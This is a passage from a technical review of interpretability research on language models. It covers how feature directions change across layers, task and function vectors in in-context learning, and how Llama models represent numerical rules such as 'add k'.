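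A different experiment suggests that feature directions usually change little from one layer to the next. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models still made the same top prediction 72–95% of the time, although changes to the first layer were catastrophic. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. If most features changed direction sharply at every layer, a layer that ran one step early or late would read the wrong directions. The swap results are compatible with Henry's results if moderate changes accumulate over many layers, or if the features that rotate most have little effect on ordinary predictions.

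### A rotation shared by all features

Features can change direction between layers while keeping the same angles to each other. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer language models and found the rotation that best mapped the residual stream at one layer onto the stream at the next. Oskin fitted this rotation to ordinary tokens, without concept labels. In the earlier part of the network, it still predicted how the concept directions moved, with an R² of 0.93 (1 is a perfect fit).

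A network that only adds vectors can still rotate its features. Suppose a layer reads a stream (a, b) and adds (−0.2b, 0.2a). A feature at (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.2), and one at (0, 1) moves to (−0.2, 1). Both turn by about 11° and become 2% longer, and they stay perpendicular. If a model works this way, one matrix per layer is enough to update every probe.

A shared rotation would fit the linear representation hypothesis, because every feature would still have a direction at each layer. It would contradict only the stronger claim that the direction stays the same throughout the network. Lawson and colleagues' experiment with the tuned lens gives less support for a shared rotation in other models, but the tuned lens optimises predictions and allows stretching as well as rotation. Oskin tested only one small architecture, and the baseline results come from the five of nine training runs that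 succeeded.

Training can change a direction too. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Linear probes distinguished mathematical problems from factual questions perfectly in both models, but the average cosine between the old and new probe directions was only 0.445. The task was easy, since a classifier that used only the words in the prompts was also almost perfect. Still, the example shows that high accuracy at two stages doesn't imply a fixed direction, because researchers normally train a new probe at each stage.

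Many steering experiments already allow for a feature's direction to rotate between layers. For instance, in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate difference between average activations at each layer to steer risk-taking in four models with 7–8 billion parameters.

### Where features are easiest to read

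The Othello model provides an early example of a feature that is easy to read in the middle of a network. Probes for "my disc" and "your disc" were nearly perfect at the fourth of its seven layers. The choice of feature explains why they did better than probes for black and white discs, but not why they worked so well in the middle.

Lad and colleagues found a similar pattern for word meaning. They trained probes to tell whether a word, such as "bank", had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. They saw this in several model families, with sizes from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

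Sentiment, truthfulness and refusal also peak in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues cite similar results for political perspective. But probe accuracy for places and dates rises until about halfway through the network and then levels off.

Many of the known non-linear representations are in the last layer. In Lee and colleagues' survey, these include spirals for numbers and for the elements of the periodic table, though some of the studies found them in other layers too. This is surprising because theory gives the strongest reason to expect linear features in the last layer.

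### Why the theory applies to the last layer

Because each token's score is the dot product λ(x) · γ(y) of the context vector and the token vector, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen))

Training minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. In a perfectly trained model, the dot product on the right therefore equals the true log-odds.

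Let Δ be the change in λ(x) when a context switches from male to female, for example from "He is the" to "She is the". Suppose that this switch always changes the log-odds between any given pair of tokens by the same amount. For example, it always lowers the log-odds of "king" against "queen" by 5 and those of "man" against "woman" by 5, and leaves those of "king" against "roi" unchanged. Then the dot product of Δ with each difference between token vectors is the same in every context. If these differences span the whole space, only one vector can have all these dot products, so Δ is the same in every context and gender has a fixed direction.

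Real text is less regular than this. In 2024, Yibo Jiang and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified model of language. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) describes it as showing that gradient descent, the usual training method, eventually aligns a concept's directions perfectly across contexts. Park and colleagues' formal account, discussed earlier, uses the same dot product between context and token vectors.

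Neither argument applies to the middle layers. At layer 10 of 30, the log-odds depend on the stream through twenty more layers of non-linear computation, so equal shifts in log-odds no longer imply equal shifts in the stream. In principle, a network could curve its representation at layer 10 and straighten it at layer 11 without changing its predictions or its loss. The additive residual stream makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Linear features in the middle layers therefore need an explanation besides the final softmax, such as how later blocks read the stream.

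### A theory of the layers in between

Yang and colleagues tried to extend the theory to inner layers. They measured the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts, for example between "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman". A cosine of 1 means the two directions are parallel, as in the parallelogram test for addition.

They solved the training dynamics for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. If all layers contribute equally, the alignment α_ℓ at layer ℓ of L is

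arctanh α_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/L) · arctanh α_0 + (ℓ/L) · arctanh α_L

where α_0 is the alignment of the inputs and α_L that of the last hidden layer. The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1, so a step from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than one from 0.20 to 0.25. If the alignment is 0.2 in the inputs and 0.9 in the last of six layers, for example, the formula gives 0.68 at the third.

The alignment can therefore rise or fall steadily with depth, but it can't peak in the middle. It rose from layer to layer in small image classifiers and in DINOv3, a vision transformer. For language, Yang and colleagues tested only the final residual stream of Gemma 4 E2B.

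Still, a mid-layer peak in probe accuracy doesn't refute the theory, because accuracy depends on more than alignment. Suppose we train a probe in one context and use it in another. Yang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, its error rate is approximately

Φ(−α · s / 2)

where s is the distance between the two classes in the new context, divided by the spread along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.6 and s = 4, the error is about 12%. If a later layer has a higher alignment of 0.8 but an s of only 2, the error is 21%. A feature can become more consistent across contexts and still be harder to read, because its signal has become weaker relative to everything else.

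Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, certain activation functions cannot improve a positive alignment and generally weaken it. In Gemma 4 E2B, they removed the non-linearity from the MLP just before the final residual stream and compared 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. The alignment improved for all 18 pairs, and the accuracy of transferred probes rose by about one percentage point on average. Activation functions may contribute to a decline near the output, but every MLP has one, so they don't explain why the decline starts where it does.

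### Why might the middle layers be best?

Part of the mismatch arises because the theory concerns concepts that distinguish possible next tokens, such as the gender in "king" and "queen", while probes often target properties of the preceding text, such as whether a film review is positive. If the review continues with "I saw it at the", its sentiment hardly affects the next word, so there is little need to keep it in the last layer. Lee and colleagues also caution that the results about token vectors and the probing experiments in the middle layers concern different kinds of linear representation.

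Lad and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They divide the network's work into four overlapping stages:

1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens, for example joining the pieces of a long word.
2. Middle layers build features that describe the meaning of the text.
3. Later layers use these features to predict the next token.
4. The final layers suppress features that no longer help.

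Applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each layer gave uncertain predictions through the early and middle layers, even where probes could already recover word meanings well. From about the middle on, more neurons had output vectors that strongly raised the scores of particular tokens. These neurons were most common at roughly 85% of the model's depth, after which neurons that lowered scores became more numerous.

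Oskin's small models show a similar change late in the network. On average, the final prediction became and remained the top candidate from layer 9.2 of 12, and for 39% of tokens this happened only at the last layer. A rotation of the earlier residual stream explained little of the late change (R² = 0.38). The models mostly wrote the answer as new content instead of rotating old features towards the output.

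Oskin also suggests why a model might not put its predictions in the output directions, which the unembedding reads, until later layers. Attention averages information from several positions, so it could mix their predictions together if they were already in those directions. Oskin tested this by rotating the vectors that attention moves. A 10° rotation towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size, but the difference almost disappeared when the test was repeated without averaging across positions. This is good evidence that keeping intermediate information away from the output directions is useful in these models.

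But adding a prediction doesn't by itself make the old features unreadable. If the new vector is perpendicular to a feature's read direction, a probe should work as well as before. For accuracy to fall, the late layers must erase the feature, write something that overlaps with it, or add variation that the probe can't avoid. Lad and colleagues' suppression neurons could be erasing features, but the researchers identified them by their effects on token scores and didn't show that they remove the word meanings the probes had read.

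Features may also be more linear in the middle of the network because more components can read them there. The attention heads and MLPs of many later layers can use a middle-layer feature, and a linear format lets them do so with little computation. After the last layer, only the unembedding remains. However, Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks prefer features that take little computation to retrieve as largely speculative. They also cite work by Oscar Skean and colleagues, who used information theory, geometry and tests of stability to explain why middle layers often provide better representations in general. That work doesn't explain why those representations should be more linear.

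The training data may help determine which information becomes linear. As mentioned earlier, Jack Merullo and colleagues linked linear representations to how often two terms occur together in that data. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, they tested whether a linear map could turn the vector for a subject, such as "France", at an inner layer into the vector for the object, "Paris", at the last layer:

h_object = W · h_subject + b

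The same matrix W and offset b have to work for all the countries and capitals. This is a broader kind of linearity than a fixed direction for one feature, because W can change each subject's vector in a different way. The evidence is correlational, because pairs that often occur together may differ from rare pairs in other ways. A pair's frequency in the training data is also the same for every layer, so it can't by itself explain why features are easiest to read in the middle layers.

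## How does a model represent a task it has learned from examples in the prompt?

For many simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, researchers can take one vector from the model's activations on a prompt with examples and use it to make the model do the task without examples. This task vector is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples, and it often combines several features. A single vector usually fails on tasks such as reversing a list, which seem to depend on information at several positions in the prompt.

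### Extracting a task vector

Suppose a model receives this prompt:

hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →

The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last arrow, so that vector has to reflect both the task (antonyms) and the word "dark". In 2023, two groups found ways to separate the task from the word.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a dummy query:

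1. Replace "dark" with an unrelated word, such as "plum". Run the model and save the stream at the last arrow after layer L.
2. Run the model on "dark →" without any examples, and replace the stream at the arrow after layer L with the saved vector.
3. Check whether the model answers "light".

In the second run, the model can get the task only from the saved vector. That vector comes from a prompt about "plum", so the later layers have to use attention to get "dark" from its own position.

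The researchers tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The method worked best at an intermediate layer, where the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or a task vector, they reached 10–20%. This roughly meets the standard in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which requires a model to perform nearly as well with a task vector as with examples, and better than with the query alone.

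Hendel and colleagues also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that produces "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The models therefore rely mainly on the vector, even when the prompt contains examples of a different task.

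In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts. Adding this average at layer 12 of GPT-J made the model produce correct antonyms 24.3% of the time without examples. To find a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

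The task vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads in GPT-J with the largest effect across all tasks. Yin and Steinhardt later compared these function-vector heads with induction heads. With no examples in the prompt, adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten examples.

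The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

### What the vector does

The antonym vector seems to select a computation that later layers carry out. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that the vectors had much less effect in late layers, where little computation remains. The antonym vector can't work like the vector from "king" to "queen", because if adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would lead back to the start, so v would have to be zero.

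The researchers also checked whether a task vector is only a list of likely answers. Multiplying the vector for country capitals by the unembedding matrix gives high scores to "Moscow", "Paris" and other capitals. They built new vectors that matched each original only on its 100 highest-scoring tokens. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals, and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. A list of likely answers can therefore account for much of the capitals vector's accuracy but very little of the antonym vector's.

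So "the task is antonyms" can be a direction in the stream even though carrying out the task is non-linear.

### Adding up the examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested whether each example contributes its own part of the task vector. They took the vector v from a prompt with n examples, using the summed outputs of the function-vector heads. To get the contribution v_i of example i, they ran the model again but let the last token attend only to that example and the query. They then fitted

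v ≈ w_1 · v_1 + w_2 · v_2 + … + w_n · v_n

with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. For prompts with three, five or ten examples, the average cosine between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the average R² was at least 0.875. Adding the fitted vector to prompts without examples recovered most of the effect of the original.

Some of this additivity follows from the architecture, because an attention head's output is always a weighted sum over positions. It is less obvious that one weight per example should be enough for many heads at once, or that the same weights should work across prompts.

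The examples' contributions add up, but their weights depend on the rest of the prompt. Suppose the task is to capitalise the first letter of a word. The example "Paris → Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits plain copying, while "apple → Apple" rules copying out. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one, the function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference was stronger when the examples could attend to earlier examples. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous ones.

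Adding up examples differs from adding up features. Composition as addition, in Chris Olah's sense, requires tasks with a shared part to form a parallelogram. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They combined three task vectors to make a fourth:

"capital of the last country" = "copy the last" + "capital of the first" − "copy the first"

In GPT-J, this vector produced the right answer (here, "Paris") 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32% for the model with ten examples in its prompt. But adding task vectors in this way doesn't work for every task. When the task was to translate the last word into French, the summed vector was right 6% of the time, compared with 16% for the extracted vector and 45% for the model with examples.

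### Tasks in a small subspace

The vectors for related tasks may lie in a small subspace of the residual stream if the tasks share features. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, and prompts with 12 examples. The model answered 66.0% of queries correctly with intact examples and 40.0% with corrupted ones.

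For each query, the researchers copied part of the stream at layer 30 from the intact run into the corrupted run:

| Part of the stream copied | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

The number of dimensions varied from 68 to 73 between runs. In Qwen2.5-7B, 45 of 3,584 dimensions restored 83.7% of the gap.

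The result shows that a small subspace has a large causal effect, but it is weaker evidence that this subspace represents the task. The subspace was found by looking for directions in the activations that varied together with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. Layer 30 is also close to the end of the network, and copying the full residual stream had almost no effect before layer 15. The subspace may therefore carry the answer "Paris" rather than the task "name the capital".

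The number of dimensions also suggests that the 34 relations don't each have one fixed vector, since 34 vectors can span at most 34 dimensions, about half as many as the subspace has.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took an entity that appears in two relations and replaced its activations in the learned subspace for one relation with those for the other. This switched the answer to the second relation's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size. The particular directions therefore matter, but because the entity stayed the same, the replacement could also have transferred the second answer itself. A better test would copy the subspace from a different query, as with the dummy query "plum". If the subspace carries the task, the model should apply the copied task to its own query.

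The 0% result for the rest of the stream also depends on the set-up. Tang and colleagues took the change that 12 examples cause in the stream and added parts of it to a run without examples. Adding only the part outside the subspace brought accuracy to 58%, compared with about 66% for the part inside it and 75% for the full prompt. They accept that the subspace carries most of the recoverable information about the task but not all of it.

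### Recognising a task before carrying it out

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split task vectors into features. Passing a task vector through the autoencoder directly gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant. The vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't resemble the single activations the autoencoder was trained on. They therefore adjusted the features' strengths to make the model do the task as well as possible, with a penalty for using many features. This removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect.

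In Gemma-1 2B, which has 18 layers, they found two kinds of features:

- Task-detection features respond to a completed example. In "hot → cold", an antonym detector is active at "cold". Steering with these features worked best at layer 11.
- Task-execution features respond just before the model has to produce an answer, mainly at the arrows. In ordinary text such as "hot and cold", an antonym executor is active at "and". Steering with these features worked best at layer 12.

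In a test of whether detection leads to execution, removing the detection features' directions while holding the attention weights fixed made the matching execution features much weaker for most tasks. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

These results suggest that the model first writes a feature for "this was an antonym pair" at the answers in the examples, and that attention heads and MLPs then use it to write a feature for "give an antonym next" at the arrow. The two features appear at different positions and layers and have different directions, although a person might describe both as "the antonym task". The evidence for the order is stronger than for the exact layers, because the search for circuits covered only layers 10–17 and the features also have effects at other layers.

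Some tasks need more than one execution feature. Translation tasks, for example, shared a general translation feature and needed another for the language. A task vector for translation is therefore better described as a sum of features than as a single feature, which would explain why the vectors for related tasks lie close together.

### Two steps in a geography puzzle

Some tasks have an intermediate step that the examples never mention. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-27B on prompts such as this one:

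Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,

The answer is "Ottawa", because Oshawa is in Canada. A model could have learned a direct association between the two cities, or it could first identify the country and then find its capital.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers copied the outputs of attention heads from one prompt to another that involved a different country and asked for a different kind of answer. For example, the first prompt might ask for the telephone code of the country where a university is located, and the second for the capital of the country where a city is located. If a head's output carried the finished answer, copying it should make the model predict the first country's telephone code. If it carried only the country, the model should predict the first country's capital.

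The second prediction was largely correct. Copying the output of two heads in layer 24 put the other country's capital among the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time, and made it the top answer more than 40% of the time. Before the intervention, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Heads in later layers then mapped the country to the requested kind of answer.

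The layer-24 heads also gave similar outputs for prompts about the same country, whether the prompt asked for a capital or a telephone code. So the country and the kind of answer are at least partly separate in the model, and it combines them later. This is more convincing evidence of separation than the subspace experiment, because the copied vector came from a prompt with a different correct answer.

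The two-step mechanism became more important as the number of examples increased. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, had a weaker and noisier version of it and was much less accurate.

### Where a single vector fails

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical reason why one vector might not be enough. They propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single example made by blending the original ones. In a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax, the prediction for a query x is proportional to

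y_1 (x_1 · x) + y_2 (x_2 · x) + … + y_n (x_n · x)

where x_i and y_i are the input and output of example i.

Suppose the task is to copy the input, and the two examples are (1, 0) → (1, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 1). For the query (1, 0), summing the two examples' separate contributions correctly gives (1, 0). Adding the examples together first gives a single blended example, (1, 1) → (1, 1), and the prediction is then (1, 1) for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). With only one example, every prediction is a multiple of the same output, so the mapping from queries to predictions is limited to rank one.

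Dong and colleagues built tasks from one-to-one mappings that no rank-one predictor can solve, and found that task vectors also failed on these tasks in real language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts that still contained examples improved accuracy on a range of tasks. But the rank-one limit can't apply to real models in its simple form, since one task vector for capitals produces a different capital for each country. The model already stores those pairs in its weights, so the vector only has to select the right relation.

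*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, October 2026) compared several ways of replacing the examples in a prompt. The model received lists of 5 to 12 letters and had to convert the letters to uppercase, reverse their order, or remove all but the first occurrence of each letter.

Their own method, the task operator, is based on an exact equation for the output u of an attention head:

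u = w · u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it ignored the examples, w is the share of its attention that goes to anything other than the examples, and b is what it copies from the examples. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, w is 0.3. For each head and kind of position, the researchers averaged w and b over 32 prompts, then applied the averages to prompts without examples. The averaged b is the same for every input, but w · u′ depends on the current input.

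They compared the operator with four earlier methods. The methods from Hendel and colleagues and from Todd and colleagues each insert a single fixed vector at one layer. In-context vectors intervene at every layer, and a conceptor multiplies the activations by a matrix. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Without examples or an intervention, both models scored 0 on all three tasks.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: uppercase | reverse | deduplicate | Llama 3.1 8B: uppercase | reverse | deduplicate |
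|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | 100 | 67 | 77 | 100 | 48 | 38 |
| Hendel and colleagues | 95 | 9 | 9 | 88 | 6 | 2 |
| Todd and colleagues | 98 | 21 | 57 | 51 | 6 | 2 |
| In-context vectors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conceptor | 91 | 5 | 5 | 82 | 7 | 2 |
| Task operator | 100 | 60 | 66 | 100 | 52 | 28 |

Single vectors mostly work for uppercasing and fail for the other two tasks. The conceptor fails in the same way, so using a single vector isn't the only problem.

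The operator's effect also depends on which tokens it is applied to. When Xiong and colleagues applied it in Qwen3-4B only to the fixed words of the prompt, such as "Input" and "Output", the model still scored 100% on uppercasing. Accuracy fell from 39% to 8% on reversing and from 17% to 9% on removing duplicates. Reversing depended most on intervening at the input letters, while removing duplicates depended most on intervening at the letters the model generated.

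This makes sense because attention moves information only forwards, so a vector inserted at the end of the prompt can't change how the model has processed the earlier letters. If examples of reversal cause the model to record extra information at each letter, such as its distance from the end, a vector at the last token can't replace that step.

The researchers also tested the two parts of the operator separately on the fixed words. With only w or only b, accuracy on uppercasing fell from 100% to 0%, so this operator needs both parts. They conclude more broadly that adding a vector isn't enough, but the method from Todd and colleagues only adds a vector, and it scored 95% on uppercasing in the same model.

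A single vector can be enough to start a familiar task, but it may contain several features, and other tasks depend on different information at different positions. A task therefore doesn't always correspond to one direction. This is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, which doesn't require a whole task to be one feature. When a single vector fails on a task, a suitable vector may still exist, because the result depends on how researchers extract it. In Qwen3-8B, for example, one single-vector method removed duplicates with 57% accuracy and the other with 9%.

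## Are the parts of a numerical rule added at different layers?

Language models often carry out the steps of a two-step task at different layers. There is much less evidence that they write separate properties of one answer, such as its size and whether it is odd, at different layers. In the best-studied numerical task, the same three attention heads carry information about both properties.

### The rule y = 2x + 3

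The idea that each property has its own layer comes from *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* (2024), a blog post also published on the forum LessWrong. The author gave Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a list of 12 pairs that follow the rule y = 2x + 3, such as (28, 59) and (86, 175). The author then copied the residual stream from this run into a run without examples, one layer at a time. Layer 12 was the first at which the second run did something like the task, giving answers of about 2x.

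Next, the author disabled attention heads in the run with examples and repeated the copying:

- Disabling every head in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the model's own answer, but copying now didn't work until layer 14. Heads in layer 13 became very active, which suggests that they act as backups.
- Disabling layer 13 moved the first working layer from 14 to 16, and heads in layer 15 became very active.
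- With layer 15 disabled, the model still answered correctly, but copying no longer produced "about 2x" at any layer. Instead, it transferred almost the exact answer from the run with examples. The author adds that the model worked out the answer's oddness later still.

The post proposes that the model adds features for "a number", "odd" and "about 2x" to the residual stream at different points, and that their sum, together with information about x, gives 2x + 3. It presents this as support for the linear representation hypothesis.

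The experiments copy the whole stream at once, so they don't separate these three features, and the post gives no accuracy figures. If x is 40, an answer of 81 could come from a feature for "about 2x" or from an imprecise version of the whole rule, since 2x + 3 is 83. An answer of 82 could occur because oddness is still missing or because the number isn't exact yet. No experiment isolates the feature for "a number".

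A better test would copy activations between prompts whose rules differ in one property. The rules 2x + 3 and 2x + 4 give answers of almost the same size, but the first gives odd numbers and the second gives even numbers. The rules 2x + 3 and 4x + 3 both give odd numbers, but of different sizes. If the model adds size before parity, copying at some layers should change the size of the answer but not whether it is odd.

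### Adding up evidence

The post also argues that the model strengthens each feature by Bayesian updating as it reads more examples. Let A be the model's belief that a pattern holds and B = 1 − A the belief that it doesn't. Suppose an example that fits the pattern has probability c if the pattern holds and 1 − c if it doesn't. After one such example, the beliefs become

A_new = A · c / (A · c + B · (1 − c))

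B_new = B · (1 − c) / (A · c + B · (1 − c))

(The post has c − 1 in the numerator of the second formula, which would make the probability negative, but its later formulas use 1 − c.) Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

log(A_new / B_new) = log(A / B) + log(c / (1 − c))

Each example that fits the pattern therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds. With a prior belief of 0.1 and c = 0.8, each example multiplies the odds by 4:

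| Examples seen | Odds | Log-odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | −2.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 7.11 | 1.96 | 0.88 |

If the length of a vector tracked the log-odds, each example could update the belief by adding one more copy of the vector. The order of the additions wouldn't matter, so different features could build up at different layers. The post's author considers this claim weaker than the one about redundant heads.

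The argument shows that such a mechanism is possible, but not that Llama 3 8B uses it. Any Bayesian learner's log-odds add up this way, however it stores them, so additive evidence alone isn't a reason to believe in linear features. The calculation also concerns the number of examples, and it doesn't predict that "odd" and "about 2x" will appear at different layers.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar account on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether it would say certain statements, after up to 128 examples with the answers that a narcissist or a psychopath, for instance, would give. They modelled the log-odds that the model would answer in character as

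b + γ · N^(1 − α) + a · m

where N is the number of examples, m is the strength of a steering vector for the persona, and the other four numbers are fitted to the model's behaviour. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Because of the exponent 1 − α, each example adds less evidence than the one before, whereas the post assumes that every example adds the same amount. If α were 0.5 in the example above, the belief after one, two and three examples would be 0.31, 0.44 and 0.55 instead of 0.31, 0.64 and 0.88.

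The steering term is better evidence for a linear feature, because adding a longer vector shifted the log-odds roughly in proportion to its length. This held only for moderate lengths, and steering usually worked at only one or a few layers. The experiments used yes-or-no questions about personas, so they don't show that a model stores "about 2x" as a linear feature.

#### Averages and sums

Attention makes it harder to add one copy of a vector for each example, because a head's attention weights sum to one and its output is therefore a weighted average. If every example supplies the same vector v and the head divides all its attention among them, its output is v whether there are three examples or twelve.

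The output can grow with the number of examples if the head gives part of its attention to something else. Suppose the first token of the prompt gets nine times as much attention as any single example. With n examples, their combined share is n/(n + 9), which is 10% for one example, 25% for three and 57% for twelve. The output grows almost in proportion to n at first and then more slowly. Heads often give most of their attention to the first token. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, cite a measurement of almost 80% for Llama 3 405B.

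This may be one reason later examples count for less, though Bigelow and colleagues didn't study attention. A model could also accumulate evidence in other ways. For example, it could use information from earlier examples to strengthen the signal at each later one, which is closer to what the post describes.

### Three heads for "add k"

Hu and colleagues studied a simpler rule, "add k to the input", in much more detail. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B prompts with five examples, using inputs up to 100 and values of k up to 30. The model answered 87% of these prompts correctly.

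To find the heads that matter, the researchers averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with the same k. They then looked for a weighted sum of these averages that would make the model add k without any examples. They trained one weight between 0 and 1 for each of the model's 1,024 heads, with a penalty that pushed the weights towards zero. Only 33 heads got a weight above 0.2, and the rest were below 0.01. Adding the unweighted sum of these 33 heads' average outputs to the stream gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for 33 heads chosen by the earlier method of Todd and colleagues.

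Many of the 33 heads might do the same thing for every k, such as making the answer a number. To check this, the researchers replaced some heads' outputs with an average over all 30 values of k. This keeps what the heads contribute to every "add k" task but removes the information about k itself. The table shows the accuracy when only the heads in certain layers (numbered from 0) kept that information:

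| Layers whose heads keep information about k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All layers | 85% |
| 13 and 15 | 83% |
| 15 only | 71% |
| 13 only | 27% |
| 14 only | 3% |
| All layers except 13 and 15 | 5% |

A model that always added the same number would be right about 3% of the time, so the heads outside layers 13 and 15 contribute almost no usable information about k. Three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, contribute most of the information about k. When only these three kept that information, accuracy was 79%.

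The researchers also removed the information about k from these three heads in ordinary prompts with five examples. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to three other heads from the 33 usually made almost no difference. The model can evidently still get k from elsewhere in many cases, which fits the post's observation that Llama 3 8B has redundant heads.

These experiments locate the heads, but they don't show that the model needs their outputs in a particular order. The researchers added the outputs of all 33 heads at a single layer, about a third of the way through the network, although many of the heads are in later layers. The model still added k correctly, so it can use the parts of the task when it receives them all at the same layer.

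### Is there a feature for "odd"?

For each of the three heads, six directions account for 97% of the variation between the 30 values of k. Keeping only these six directions in each head reduced accuracy from 79% to 76%. Hu and colleagues then found combinations of the six along which the head's output rises and falls regularly as k increases:

- Four directions, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 10, represent the last digit of k.
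- Two directions, with periods of 25 and 50, represent its approximate size.

The period 10 appears twice because a circle takes two dimensions. Interventions on the most important head supported this division. When the researchers kept only the four directions for the last digit, the answer's last digit was usually right even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those directions, most of the errors were in the last digit.

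As in the number helix, the direction with period 2 amounts to a one-dimensional feature, here for "k is odd". The post instead proposed a feature for whether the answer is odd, which is true of 2x + 3 for every whole number x. With "add 3", the answer is odd only if x is even. The model needs a non-linear step to compute whether x + k is odd, because that depends on whether exactly one of x and k is odd.

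The model doesn't seem to depend much on the period-2 direction. Removing it from the most important head didn't consistently cause errors in the answer or in whether the answer was odd. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a random guess about oddness is right half the time. Another likely reason is that the two period-10 directions already determine the last digit of k, and therefore whether k is odd. This makes oddness an unusual property to look for, because a model that represents the last digit doesn't need a separate feature for oddness.

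All three heads have the same six periods, so layer 13 adds both whether k is odd and roughly how large it is, and layer 15 adds both again. For "add k", this is evidence against the two properties being added at different layers, although later layers might use them at different times.

Ordinary addition shows a similar pattern. Feucht and colleagues replaced 16 dimensions of the stream just after the MLP in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which changed the sum to the one they intended 96.6% of the time. This MLP writes to the base-10 circles described earlier, so it helps determine both whether the sum is odd and how large it is.

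### Examples that correct each other

Hu and colleagues also traced how the most important head gets k from the examples. It attends mainly to the answers, and at each answer y_i it picks up a signal for the difference y_i − x_i. When the five examples used different values of k, each answer supplied a signal for its own difference.

This fits part of the mechanism proposed in the post, in which one head moves information about x to the position of y, an MLP computes how x and y are related, and a later head moves the result to the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues confirmed the last step but didn't study how the model computes the difference.

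If the examples worked as the post assumes, each one would add the same amount regardless of the others. To test this, the researchers took 100 prompts with the same k and measured how strongly the stream at each of the five answers pointed in the head's direction for that k. They then calculated the correlation for each of the ten pairs of positions. On average over all values of k, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 and the positive ones to 0.27. So when the signal from one example was unusually weak, the signals from others tended to be stronger.

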